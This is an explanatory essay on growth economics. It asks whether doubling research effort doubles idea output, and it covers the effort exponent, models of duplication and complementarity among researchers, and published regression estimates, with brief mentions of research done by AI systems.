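# Does doubling research effort double the output of ideas? Duplication and complementarity among researchers

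## What the question means: the exponent on research effort

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology as something that research produces, and they ask how much output rises when inputs rise, as they do for any other kind of production. If a country, an industry or a scientific field doubles its number of researchers, progress may double. It may rise by less, because some researchers repeat one another's work, or by more, because they divide problems among themselves and supply one another with tools and results. Economists express the net effect as a single number, an exponent on research effort. Forecasts of what would happen if many copies of an AI system did research at once use the same exponent.

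A firm that wants to make twice as many computer chips can build a second factory identical to the first, with the same machines and materials and equally capable workers. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) uses this example to explain why economists usually assume that, for ordinary goods, doubling the inputs doubles the output. The firm doesn't need a second chip design, because any number of factories can use the same one at once. Economists call such a good nonrival.

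Nonrivalry makes ideas so valuable, but it also means the factory argument fails when the product is itself an idea. A second factory's chips are useful even if they are identical to the first's, but a second laboratory that invents the same chip design adds nothing to the stock of designs, apart from some reassurance that the first laboratory got it right. Copying a laboratory therefore does not guarantee twice the output. How much output rises depends on how much the two laboratories' work overlaps and how much each helps the other.

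### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, use this form (with the letter I in place of L):

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) L^λ

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. For a single technology, the measure can be much narrower. In one case, Erdil and colleagues measure the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish by how little computation it needs to reach a given standard of play. dA/dt is the increase in A per unit of time, so the left-hand side is the proportional rate of progress. A value of 0.02 means that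 technology improves by 2 per cent a year. L is research effort, the amount of research work going on at one time, measured in researchers, researcher-equivalents or deflated spending. The constant θ sets the scale.

The difficulty exponent, β, describes how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. It is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries make present researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. They also leave fewer ideas to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond with a limited stock. Jones writes the equation for dA/dt, without dividing by A, and uses φ for the exponent on A, so his φ is 1 minus β. Progress can therefore slow in percentage terms even when φ is positive. If φ is 0.5, each researcher adds more to technology in absolute terms as knowledge accumulates, but β is also 0.5, so a constant number of researchers produces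 a declining percentage rate of progress.

If λ, the effort exponent, is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of new ideas for a given stock of knowledge. Values below 1 mean that researchers working at the same time duplicate or obstruct each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Values above 1 mean that complementarity, the tendency of researchers to make each other more productive, outweighs duplication. The table shows what a few values of λ imply, with the rate of progress before the increase set to 1.

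| Effort exponent (λ) | Rate of progress after doubling effort | Rate of progress after a hundredfold increase | Progress per researcher after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 316 | 3.16 |

A small error in λ matters more the larger the change in research effort. Someone who assumes that λ is 1 when the true value is 0.75 will overstate the effect of a doubling by 19 per cent, which is tolerable in most economic forecasting. The same mistake overstates the effect of a hundredfold increase by a factor of more than three.

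The exponent applies to the amount of research going on at the same time, and total researcher-years are a poor substitute for that. For example, 100 researchers working for two years and 200 working for one both put in 200 researcher-years. But if λ is 0.5, and technology changes too little in the meantime to affect the difficulty of research, the larger group produces only about 71 per cent as much as the smaller one.

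### Immediate and lasting effects

Doubling research effort immediately multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If β is above zero, the faster rate does not last, because faster progress also brings researchers to the harder problems sooner. Technology still remains more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and the size of that gain depends on both β and λ.

To see how, suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n. Technology can grow at a constant rate g only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant, which requires L^λ and A^β to grow at the same pace. L^λ grows at the rate λn and A^β at the rate βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

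g = λn/β

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research and is written r. In the long run, technology therefore grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year and r is 0.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The absolute size of the research workforce does not appear in the formula, so Jones concludes that moving a larger share of the workforce into research raises the long-run level of income per person but does not change its long-run growth rate.

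With g constant, rearranging the same equation gives the level of technology, A = (θ/g)^(1/β) L^(λ/β). An economy with twice the research effort at every date ends up with 2^r times the technology. So r is also the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of effort.

A numerical example shows both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.75, β is 1.5 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, so that technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If research effort doubles overnight and then resumes its 4 per cent growth, technological growth jumps to about 3.4 per cent. After 23 years it has fallen to about 2.5 per cent, and technology is about 22 per cent ahead of where it would have been. Eventually growth returns to 2 per cent and the lead settles at 41 per cent.

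With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the immediate jump is smaller, a factor of 1.41, but r is 2, so doubling research effort eventually quadruples the level of technology. Research effort can have a very large long-run return despite heavy duplication, provided that progress does not get much harder.

This makes λ hard to measure. Over long periods of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can compute r from data on technology and effort. But they can't infer λ from r alone, because a λ of 1 with a β of 2 gives an r of 0.5, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, such as an episode in which effort changed sharply before technology had time to change, or a direct count of duplicated work.

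In one respect, though, λ is easier to compare across technologies than r. Suppose one engineer measures chip technology by transistors per unit of area and another by transistors per unit of length. The first measure is the square of the second, so it grows twice as fast in percentage terms. From the same history, the first engineer will find an r twice as large as the second engineer's, but both will find the same λ. Values of r for different technologies are therefore hard to compare unless the measures of progress are comparable.

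### Where the equation came from

The long-run formula breaks down if β is zero, which is the case the modern literature started from. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, every researcher can draw on the whole existing stock of knowledge, and total research output is the sum of individual researchers' contributions. Erdil and colleagues note that this amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0. Romer chose the linear form largely for analytical convenience, so his assumption that λ is 1 provides no evidence about duplication.

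In Romer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate, and a research workforce that keeps expanding makes growth keep accelerating. Economists call this the scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts it, and proposed a modified version of the model in which long-run growth depends on the rate of population growth. The equation with both exponents left free derives from that paper, and Erdil and colleagues call it the Jones law of motion.

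The failure of the scale effect is not evidence for stepping on toes, meaning a λ below 1. If β is zero, any positive λ makes growth accelerate as the research workforce expands, though a λ of 0.5 makes it accelerate more slowly than a λ of 1 would. A β above zero removes the acceleration, so the case for a λ below 1 needs separate evidence.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999), which first circulated in 1995, examines whether a market economy does too much or too little research. Jones and Williams use the phrase "stepping on toes" for the congestion that arises when many firms do research at once. It may be accidental, as when two researchers, unaware of each other, discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. It may also be deliberate, as when firms knowingly race each other to produce a more powerful computer chip because the winner gets a patent or a head start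 in the market. Their model limits λ to at most 1, so complementarity can never outweigh duplication. Jones later required only that λ be positive, though he still thought duplication was a reason to expect a value below 1.

### Four reasons why output per researcher falls

When a field adds researchers and progress per researcher declines, duplication is only one possible cause. Ideas may have become harder to find, the new researchers may be less able than the earlier ones, or there may be too little equipment or computing for everyone. Strictly, "stepping on toes" refers only to duplication, including researchers getting in each other's way. Estimates of λ often include the other causes too, because economists' data on research rarely separate them.

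Duplication (λ in the equation) depends on how many people are doing research now, while difficulty (β) depends on how much researchers have already found. If half the researchers in an overcrowded field left, the average output of those who stayed would recover immediately, but they would still face the same problems.

Computer chips show why the two are hard to separate. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a 2020 study by Jones, Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which found that keeping up the doubling of chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The rate of progress on the left-hand side of the equation was the same at both dates, so the rise in L^λ must have exactly offset the rise in A^β. The 18-fold figure is consistent with a λ of 1 and problems that had become 18 times harder, but also with a λ of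 0.5 and problems only about four times harder, in which case duplication in a much larger workforce accounts for the rest of the decline in output per researcher.

Talent dilution is a fall in the average ability of researchers as a field recruits more of them. If a field doubles its headcount but the newcomers are on average only 80 per cent as productive as the existing researchers, effective effort rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if nobody duplicates work and the true λ is 1, an economist who counts heads will see progress rise by a factor of 1.8 and infer a λ of about 0.85. Measuring effort in money does not solve the problem. Rapid growth in research spending can drive up researchers' pay, so twice the money buys less than twice the work. Economists correct for this by dividing spending by wages, but Erdil and colleagues, citing work by Ekerdt and Wu, warn that the correction may still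 miss the gap between the average researcher and the last one hired.

Equipment can bias the estimate in either direction. If a field doubles its researchers but keeps the same number of microscopes or the same computing budget, people wait their turn and output per head falls, even if no two of them are working on the same thing. In most real cases, though, the equipment has grown too. Erdil and colleagues give the example of software, where growth in the computing power available for experiments contributes to progress, as well as the programmers' work. Leaving computing out of the analysis attributes its contribution to the programmers and makes the estimate of λ too high.

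The meaning of λ depends on whether effort includes equipment as well as researchers. Jones and Williams measure effort as spending on both scientists and laboratory equipment, so doubling effort in their model doubles both. Jones counts only the skilled labour of researchers and leaves physical capital out of research for simplicity. If doubling researchers alone multiplies a field's progress by 1.5, while doubling researchers and equipment together multiplies it by 2, the same facts give an exponent of about 0.58 on labour and 1 on spending. The difference matters in practice for research by AI systems. Identical copies of a system would not dilute talent, but they could still duplicate one another's work, and they would have to share the computing available for their experiments.

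## Theory: why λ could be below or above one

λ is a constant in the idea production function, but most of the mechanisms economists have proposed imply that it changes with the number of researchers. The useful quantity is then the local λ, which is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort rises by 1 per cent and the existing technology stays the same. It equals the number of ideas one more researcher would add, divided by the average number of ideas per researcher. If the average researcher produces two ideas a year and an extra researcher would add only one idea a year, the local λ is 0.5.

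### Choosing projects without coordination

Suppose a field has m equally promising projects, and each of n researchers independently picks one at random. Every project that somebody picks yields one idea. Each researcher misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/m, so all n miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^n, which is close to e^(−n/m) when m is large. The researchers therefore find about m(1 − e^(−n/m)) distinct ideas.

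With 100 projects, 100 researchers find about 63 ideas, because some projects attract two or three people and about 37 attract nobody. With 200 researchers, they find about 87. Doubling effort therefore multiplies output by 1.37, so λ is about 0.45.

To get the local value, write x for n/m, the number of researchers per project. One more researcher adds an idea only by landing on a project that nobody else has picked, which happens with probability e^(−x). The average researcher accounts for (1 − e^(−x))/x ideas. Dividing the first by the second gives:

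λ = x e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x))

| Researchers per project (x) | Projects nobody picks | Share of research that duplicates | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 21% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 14% | 57% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 5% | 68% | 0.16 |

So in a field that works this way, λ is close to 1 while projects are plentiful and falls towards zero as researchers crowd in.

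Gabrovski (2023), in *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, built a full growth model around this kind of random choice. Firms pick projects in secret, and when several complete the same one, each has an equal chance of getting the patent. He supports the secrecy assumption with survey evidence, including a finding that 67 per cent of firms that do research rate trade secrets as somewhat or highly important. In his model, a firm's chance of being the sole inventor is e^(−x), and its chance of getting the patent is (1 − e^(−x))/x, which is always larger. A firm cares about getting the patent, but society gains from an extra firm only if nobody else would have made the invention, so firms in the model have a reason to do too much research.

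An earlier draft, *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski 2017), calibrates the model and calculates that firms leave about 34 per cent of projects undone, while 39 per cent of the innovations they make are duplicates. The formula above then gives a local λ of about 0.56. These percentages come from a model fitted to an economy's broad features, so they are much weaker evidence than a count of actual duplicates would be.

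In the model, duplication also does less damage in the long run, because every completed project opens up several new ones and the pool of projects grows with the stock of inventions. If the number of firms doubles, congestion gets worse at first, but the pool then grows faster until there are as many firms per project as before. Because output depends only on the ratio of firms to projects and the size of the pool, the local β equals the local λ, and the returns to research, r, are 1 however much duplication there is.

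Better coordination would raise output, but it would not always raise λ. If a planner could assign the researchers to projects, 100 researchers would complete all 100 projects. λ would be exactly 1 up to that point and zero beyond it, because no projects would be left to assign.

Crowding into popular topics can reduce the number of ideas found and still raise λ. Suppose half of the researchers choose among ten fashionable projects and the other half among the remaining 90. Then 100 researchers find only about 48 ideas, down from 63 without the crowding, and 200 find about 70. The λ between those two points is 0.54, higher than without the crowding, because 100 researchers were already enough to finish the fashionable projects and nearly all of the growth comes from the other 90. A high rate of duplication therefore doesn't by itself establish a low λ, since a field can waste a great deal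 of effort and its output can still grow fairly well with more.

### Racing for the same discovery

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) modelled deliberate duplication, in which firms race for a patent, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz did the same soon afterwards. In the simplest version, each firm's monthly chance of success stays the same however long it has been trying.

A firm working alone might need eight years on average to make a discovery. If two such firms race to make it, the chance of a discovery in any month doubles, and the average wait falls to four years. With four firms, it falls to two years. If a new race starts whenever one ends, doubling the number of firms doubles the rate of discovery, so λ is 1 even though every firm is pursuing the same prize.

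When a firm in these models joins the race or spends more on it, part of its expected gain comes from taking the prize away from rivals, and it ignores their loss. As a result, too many firms enter, and each spends more than would be best for the industry as a whole. This waste makes L too high, but it doesn't imply that λ is low.

The result depends on research being like repeated draws in a lottery, where failed attempts leave the losers with no partial progress to discard. Most research isn't like that. Suppose each firm must first spend two years building equipment, and only then faces an average wait of eight years. The first success takes ten years on average with one firm, six with two, four with four and three with eight. The λ for successive doublings falls from 0.74 to 0.58 to 0.42 because adding firms doesn't shorten the first two years. Fixed steps like this limit how much parallel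 work can speed up research.

### Several attempts at an uncertain goal

Repeating somebody else's project is pure waste only if the first attempt was certain to succeed. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied this problem for the US Air Force, which had to decide how many competing designs to fund. His model treats development as a sequence of decisions, with parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages. He concluded that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the technical advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

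Uncertainty affects how many parallel attempts are worth funding. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 5. When p is 0.8, the second attempt raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.96, which is worth 16, but the third is worth only 3.2, less than its cost, so the right number is two. When p is 0.2, the right number is seven. Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reached the same general conclusion that more approaches are worth supporting when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to work.

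By the same arithmetic, λ is higher when each attempt is less likely to succeed. A second attempt multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 when p is 0.8, which gives a λ of 0.26, and by 1.8 when p is 0.2, which gives a λ of 0.85. Adding uncertainty to the project-choice model also raises λ. If every researcher has a 20 per cent chance of success, 100 researchers spread at random over 100 projects complete about 18 of them and 200 complete about 33, so λ is 0.86, compared with 0.45 when success is certain. Fields where most attempts fail should therefore suffer less from stepping on toes than fields where any competent team would get the answer.

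This assumes that one team's failure has no bearing on another's. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the problem can't be solved, and each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success if it can. One attempt still succeeds with probability 0.2, but the probability that at least one of two succeeds is now 0.32, compared with 0.36 for independent attempts. λ drops from 0.85 to 0.68. Teams trained in the same methods, with the same beliefs about what is feasible, will fail together more often than if their attempts were independent.

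### Taking the best of many attempts

Sometimes all the attempts work, and only the quality of the best one matters. How fast the best of n attempts improves with n depends on the tail of the quality distribution, meaning how common exceptional results are.

If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good results are rare, the expected quality of the best of n results is the average multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The best of ten results is expected to be about 2.9 times the average, the best of 100 about 5.2 times and the best of 200 about 5.9 times. Doubling the number of results from 100 to 200 therefore improves the expected best by only 13 per cent, equivalent to a λ of 0.18.

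Exceptional results are much more common with a Pareto tail. The chance that a draw exceeds some high quality q is proportional to q^(−a), and the tail is fatter when a is smaller. The quality of the best of n draws grows as n^(1/a), so if a is 2, each doubling of n improves the best result by 41 per cent.

λ equals 1/a only if each round of research starts from the best design found in the previous round, with the same distribution of percentage gains. If a laboratory works this way, testing n modifications of its current design each year and adopting the best, the year's progress is the best of n draws and λ is 1/a.

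Samuel Kortum's 1997 growth model works differently. Researchers there draw complete techniques from a distribution, and the best technique found so far stays in use until somebody finds a better one. If A is the current record and the tail is Pareto, a new draw beats it with probability A^(−a), and when it does, the average margin is A/(a − 1). With L draws per unit of time, the rate of progress is:

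(1/A)(dA/dt) = L A^(−a) / (a − 1)

Here λ is 1 and β is a. Twice as many researchers have twice the chance of breaking the record this year, and returns diminish only because the record gets higher. The returns to research are still 1/a, so the total effect of a permanently larger workforce is the same n^(1/a) as before. But a forecaster who mistook this for stepping on toes would badly underestimate the immediate effect of a sudden increase in research effort.

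With an exponential tail in the same setting, each further gain equal to the average draw takes about 2.7 times as many draws as the last, so even a research workforce growing at a steady percentage rate yields only a steady absolute gain. Charles Jones later showed that growth can still continue at a constant percentage rate if new ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients, because the number of possible recipes rises so quickly with the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations, and twenty allow about a million. This effect also comes from the accumulated stock, so it belongs to β.

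### Division of labour and the burden of knowledge

The simplest argument for a λ above 1 is that two people can learn different things. If a line of research takes 20 years of learning in total and careers last 40 years, somebody working alone has 20 years left for research. Two people who split the learning have 30 years each, so together they do three times as much research as one, which gives a λ of 1.58. A group of n people who split the learning evenly has 40n − 20 years for research. The λ falls to 1.22 for the step from two people to four and 1.10 for the step from four to eight, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. A field with 10,000 scientists already has specialists in everything, so it gains little from dividing the learning further.

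A missing specialist can also stop a project altogether. Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't know how to turn that into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin joined them. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose equation the previous section explained.)

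His paper is mainly about a different effect, however. Inventors have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and as knowledge accumulates they must either study longer or specialise more narrowly. In his model the existing fields of knowledge form a circle. Each inventor chooses a position on it and how wide an arc to master, and recruits teammates for ideas that extend beyond that arc. The model gives a formula for the long-run growth rate that makes it possible to see which exponent the burden affects:

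g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + κ(δ − 1/ε))

Here n is the growth rate of the population and, in the long run, of the research workforce. The parameter σ measures how much crowding in a speciality reduces each inventor's output, and χ measures how existing technology affects an inventor's productivity. The final term captures the burden of knowledge: δ is how fast the knowledge to be learned deepens as technology advances, ε is how steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned, and κ is how much an inventor loses by being narrower. (Benjamin Jones writes β for κ, but β already has another meaning here.)

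Comparing this with g = λn/β shows that λ is 1 − σ and β is the whole denominator. The burden of knowledge therefore makes research harder as technology advances, however many people are working at the time. For example, if σ is 0.25, χ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.5 per cent a year without a burden term and by 0.75 per cent with a burden term of 0.5. In both cases λ is 0.75.

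Benjamin Jones assumes that σ is positive, citing the standard argument about duplicated work, so λ is below 1 by assumption. Complementarity among specialists can't push λ higher in the model, because inventors spread evenly around the circle and collectively cover all of it, so an extra inventor never supplies a skill that the economy lacked.

His evidence from US patents fits the account of growing specialisation. Team size rose by 17 per cent a decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.6 years a decade, and inventors became less likely to move between technical fields. In this model teams grow because each member can do less alone, while output per inventor falls, so the growth of teams is not a sign that λ is above 1.

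### Learning from other people's research

Researchers also use each other's results, and here the division between λ and β is less clear. In a 1989 paper, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm can't simply pick up what its competitors discover. It needs research of its own to recognise, understand and apply their findings, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, review what later economists did with the idea. Cohen and Levinthal write the addition to a firm's knowledge as:

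own research + γ × (s × research by other firms in the industry + knowledge from outside the industry)

The fraction s (which they write as θ) is the share of other firms' research that becomes publicly accessible, and γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, which increases with its own research. If all firms in the industry double their research, each firm has twice as much to learn from and can absorb a larger share of it.

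If ten firms each do one unit of research, with s at 0.2, γ at 0.5 and no outside knowledge, each firm gains 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9 units. If every firm then doubles its research and γ rises to 0.6 as a result, each gains 2 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 4.16 units. Doubling effort multiplies the gain by 2.19, so λ is 1.13. This is a true complementarity between simultaneous efforts, because the current research of other firms enters the equation directly.

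Since γ can't exceed 1, the gain from better absorption eventually runs out and λ returns to 1. Cohen and Levinthal also think a firm builds absorptive capacity through past as well as current research, and the part that depends on past research is not an effect of simultaneous effort. Moreover, they measure each firm's addition to its own knowledge. When nine firms learn what a tenth has discovered, all nine gain, but the number of distinct discoveries stays the same. An economist who measures productivity across an industry would see the benefit, but one who counts inventions would miss most of it until the firms used what they had learned.

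λ also depends on where the industry's boundary is set. If each firm also learns from five units of university knowledge, which stay the same when the firms double their research, its gain rises from 4.4 to 7.16 units, and λ is only 0.70. The industry appears to have diminishing returns even though no research is duplicated, because a large part of what its firms learn comes from research that didn't double. If the universities doubled their research as well, each firm's gain would again more than double.

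Economists also use "complementarity" for an effect on incentives, and Aghion and Jaravel often mean this when they write that spillovers induce complementarities in research efforts. If a firm needs its own laboratory to exploit its rivals' findings, more research by its rivals can make it worthwhile for the firm to do more too. But spillovers also let competitors benefit from the firm's own work, and Cohen and Levinthal found that they could raise or lower research spending overall. These incentives affect how much research firms do, while λ describes what that amount of research produces.

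Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory of recombinant growth starts from the observation that many new ideas are combinations of old ones. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 possible pairs and a stock of 200 contains 19,900, so opportunities roughly quadruple when the stock doubles. This lowers β but has little effect on λ as long as each year's new ideas are few compared with the stock. If researchers add ten ideas to a stock of 100, they create 1,045 pairs that include at least one new idea. If they add twenty, they create 2,190 such pairs, which is 2.1 times as many and corresponds to a λ of 1.07.

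The two effects are harder to separate over longer periods. If researchers add 100 ideas to the original 100, they create 14,950 new pairs, and if they add 200, they create 39,900. The apparent λ is then 1.42. An economist who uses data by decade will therefore attribute to complementarity some of what annual data would attribute to the growing stock of knowledge. These pairs are only opportunities, which researchers still have to test. If there are already far more pairs than anyone could examine, doubling the researchers doubles the number they examine, and λ is 1.

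### The cost of working together

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for a group of ten and 190 for a group of twenty. If every pair talked and produced new ideas at the same rate, doubling the group would more than quadruple output, and λ would approach 2 in a large group. But people have limited time to talk. If each can keep up with only 15 colleagues, the number of pairs who work together grows in proportion to the number of people, which brings λ back to 1.

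The same relationships also take up time. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and must spend 15 minutes a week keeping up with each of the others. Ten people then have about 378 hours left for research, and twenty have 705, so λ is 0.90. It falls to 0.78 when the group doubles from twenty to forty, and to 0.42 from forty to eighty. Total research time peaks at about eighty people. Beyond that, each new colleague takes up more of the group's time than they add, and λ is negative.

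Most organisations divide people into small teams and let a few members handle contact between teams, which keeps the amount of coordination per person roughly constant. This works well when the teams' tasks are nearly independent, but badly when a change in one part of the work affects all the others. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs often limit specialisation more than the size of the market does. If that is true of research, the forces that raise λ and those that lower it are linked, because people who specialise more narrowly depend on more colleagues to finish their work.

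### Does duplication mean that there is too much research?

A market economy might do too much research if firms ignore the losses they cause each other by duplicating work. Jones and Williams weighed this effect against other gaps between the private rewards for research and its social value. Duplication and the profits that inventors take from the makers of older products both push firms towards too much research. But an inventor captures only part of what a new product is worth to its users and receives nothing for making later inventions easier, which pushes firms towards too little.

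To find a plausible range for λ, Jones and Williams used the same comparison of marginal and average returns that defines the local exponent. American industry spent about 2.2 per cent of business output on research while productivity grew by 1.25 per cent a year, so growth averaged about 0.57 points for each 1 per cent of output spent. Statistical studies of industries put the return to additional research at 30 per cent or more, so spending another 1 per cent of output would add at least 0.30 points of growth. Dividing 0.30 by 0.57 gives a λ of about 0.5, which they treated as a rough lower bound. Kortum had earlier estimated a similar parameter at about 0.2, but they doubted this estimate because it relied on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

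The bound is only as good as the 30 per cent figure, and it credits research with all productivity growth. If research caused only half of that growth, the same calculation would give a λ above 1, outside the range that their model allows. They chose not to build the bound into their calculations and reported results for a range of values. With a real interest rate of 7 per cent, their main example gives:

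| λ | Research chosen by the market (share of output) | Best level of research (share of output) | Best level relative to market level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 2.17 |
| 1 | 6.6% | 17.0% | 2.55 |

The market level is the same in every row because no firm takes account of the congestion it causes. At a λ of 0.5, making firms pay for that congestion would halve their research if nothing else changed. But letting them capture the full value of their inventions to users would raise research by 140 per cent, whatever λ is. Jones and Williams concluded that markets usually do too little research, and that the exceptions require both very strong congestion and a high interest rate. The 6.6 per cent is about three times what American industry reported spending, so the ratios in the table are more informative than the levels.

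In Gabrovski's model, by contrast, the harm from duplication always exceeds the uncompensated benefit to later inventors, and correcting that imbalance calls for a tax on research. But this comparison leaves out the gap between an invention's value to users and the inventor's profit, which is the largest of the four effects in Jones and Williams's calculations. Gabrovski acknowledges in his 2017 draft that once this gap is included, the market may do too much research or too little, depending on the parameter values.

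## Statistical estimates from countries, industries and software

Most attempts to measure λ use regression. Economists collect data on research effort and technological progress for many countries, firms or years, then estimate how much faster technology advances when effort is higher but the stock of existing ideas is the same. Published estimates of λ range from about 0.1 to more than 1, and much of that spread comes from differences in data and method.

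### How the regressions work

Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into a sum:

log(rate of progress) = log θ + λ log L − β log A

Both exponents are now slopes in a linear equation, so linear regression can estimate them. Pessoa (2005) applied this method to the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, measuring effort by the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. Economists who measure output by patents usually regress the number of new patents, rather than a percentage growth rate, on research effort and the accumulated stock of patents. The coefficient on effort is still λ, but the coefficient on the stock is φ, which is 1 − β.

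The method is hard to apply to total factor productivity (TFP) because a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use simple regression on it.

A regression can separate λ from β only if effort and the stock of ideas vary independently. Comparing countries helps, since two countries can have much the same technology and very different numbers of researchers. But countries with many researchers may also have better universities or stronger patent laws, and the estimated effect of researchers will then include the effects of those advantages. An economist can remove lasting differences between countries by comparing each country only with its own past. That also discards much of the variation in effort, so errors in the data make up a larger part of what remains.

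### Results from earlier studies

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects estimates from earlier work, most of which measures output by patents. Pakes and Griliches, and later Hall, Griliches and Hausman, studied American firms. Kortum also used American patents, while Porter and Stern compared OECD countries. Gong, Greiner and Semmler fitted a modified version of Romer's growth model to the United States and Germany, and Abdih and Joutz looked for a stable long-run relationship between knowledge and research effort. Besiroglu and colleagues write γ for the exponent on effort, which is λ here, and θ for the exponent on the stock of ideas, which is φ here. The table converts θ to β.

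| Study | Effort exponent (λ) | Difficulty exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches (1984) | 0.56 | not estimated |
| Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1988) | 0.16 to 0.34 | not estimated |
| Kortum (1993) | 0.12 to 0.30 | not estimated |
| Porter and Stern (2000) | 0.20 to 0.85 | −0.19 to 0.98 |
| Gong, Greiner and Semmler (2004) | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | 0.21 | −0.44 |

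Porter and Stern's range is wide because they tried several specifications on the same group of countries. Their most direct approach gives 0.39 to 0.48. Adding variables for international spillovers and changes over time widens the range to 0.30 to 0.85, while controls for region, language and trade lower it to 0.20 to 0.36. Besiroglu and colleagues chose 0.4 as a representative value for their illustrations.

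The firm-level studies estimate how a firm's own research affects its output, which can differ from the effect of research across a whole industry. A firm that doubles its research while its rivals keep theirs constant may win patents that those rivals would otherwise have won, which would make the estimate too high for the industry. The firm may also run out of good projects in its own line of business while the industry still has plenty, which would make the estimate too low.

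Abdih and Joutz's negative β is odd because it means that research gets easier as knowledge accumulates, so a constant number of researchers would produce ever faster percentage growth. Part of the explanation may be how these studies measure the stock of ideas. A country that patents heavily for any lasting reason, such as a large pharmaceutical industry, will have many new patents and a large stock of old ones. This correlation can bias the estimate of φ upward and, by leaving less variation for the number of current researchers to explain, bias the estimate of λ downward.

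Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates in a meta-regression, which treats each earlier estimate as an observation and uses details of how each study was done as explanatory variables. The average λ was around 0.2, well below the rough lower bound of 0.5 that Jones and Williams derived from the returns to research in American industry. With a λ of 0.2, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only 15 per cent, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 2.5.

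They also found some evidence of publication bias. Journals and authors tend to prefer publishing statistically significant results, and a small, noisy study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large. This bias usually makes the average of published estimates too high, so it probably doesn't explain why the average is as low as 0.2.

Estimates of λ depend on the data and method used. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measure research effort by labour, include variables for international links, use population as a proxy for the pool of knowledge, or estimate λ with instrumental variables. They found lower values in studies that measure research effort by population or include only rich countries.

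Measurement error could explain some of this pattern. Suppose that, among countries with the same stock of ideas, half of the variation in recorded research effort is error. The estimate of λ would then be half its true value, 0.2 instead of 0.4 for example, because the error has no effect on the output of ideas. Population is a particularly crude measure of research effort, so studies that use it are likely to produce low estimates.

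An instrumental variable shifts research effort and affects progress only through that effort. Economists use it to isolate changes in effort that are unrelated to errors in the data or to how promising a field looks. This method gives higher estimates of λ, so ordinary regressions may underestimate it, although a poorly chosen instrument can also introduce bias.

The result for rich countries is harder to interpret. These countries have larger research workforces, which may mean more duplication. But they also resemble one another more closely, so measurement error makes up a larger share of the measured differences between them.

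### Errors that the studies share

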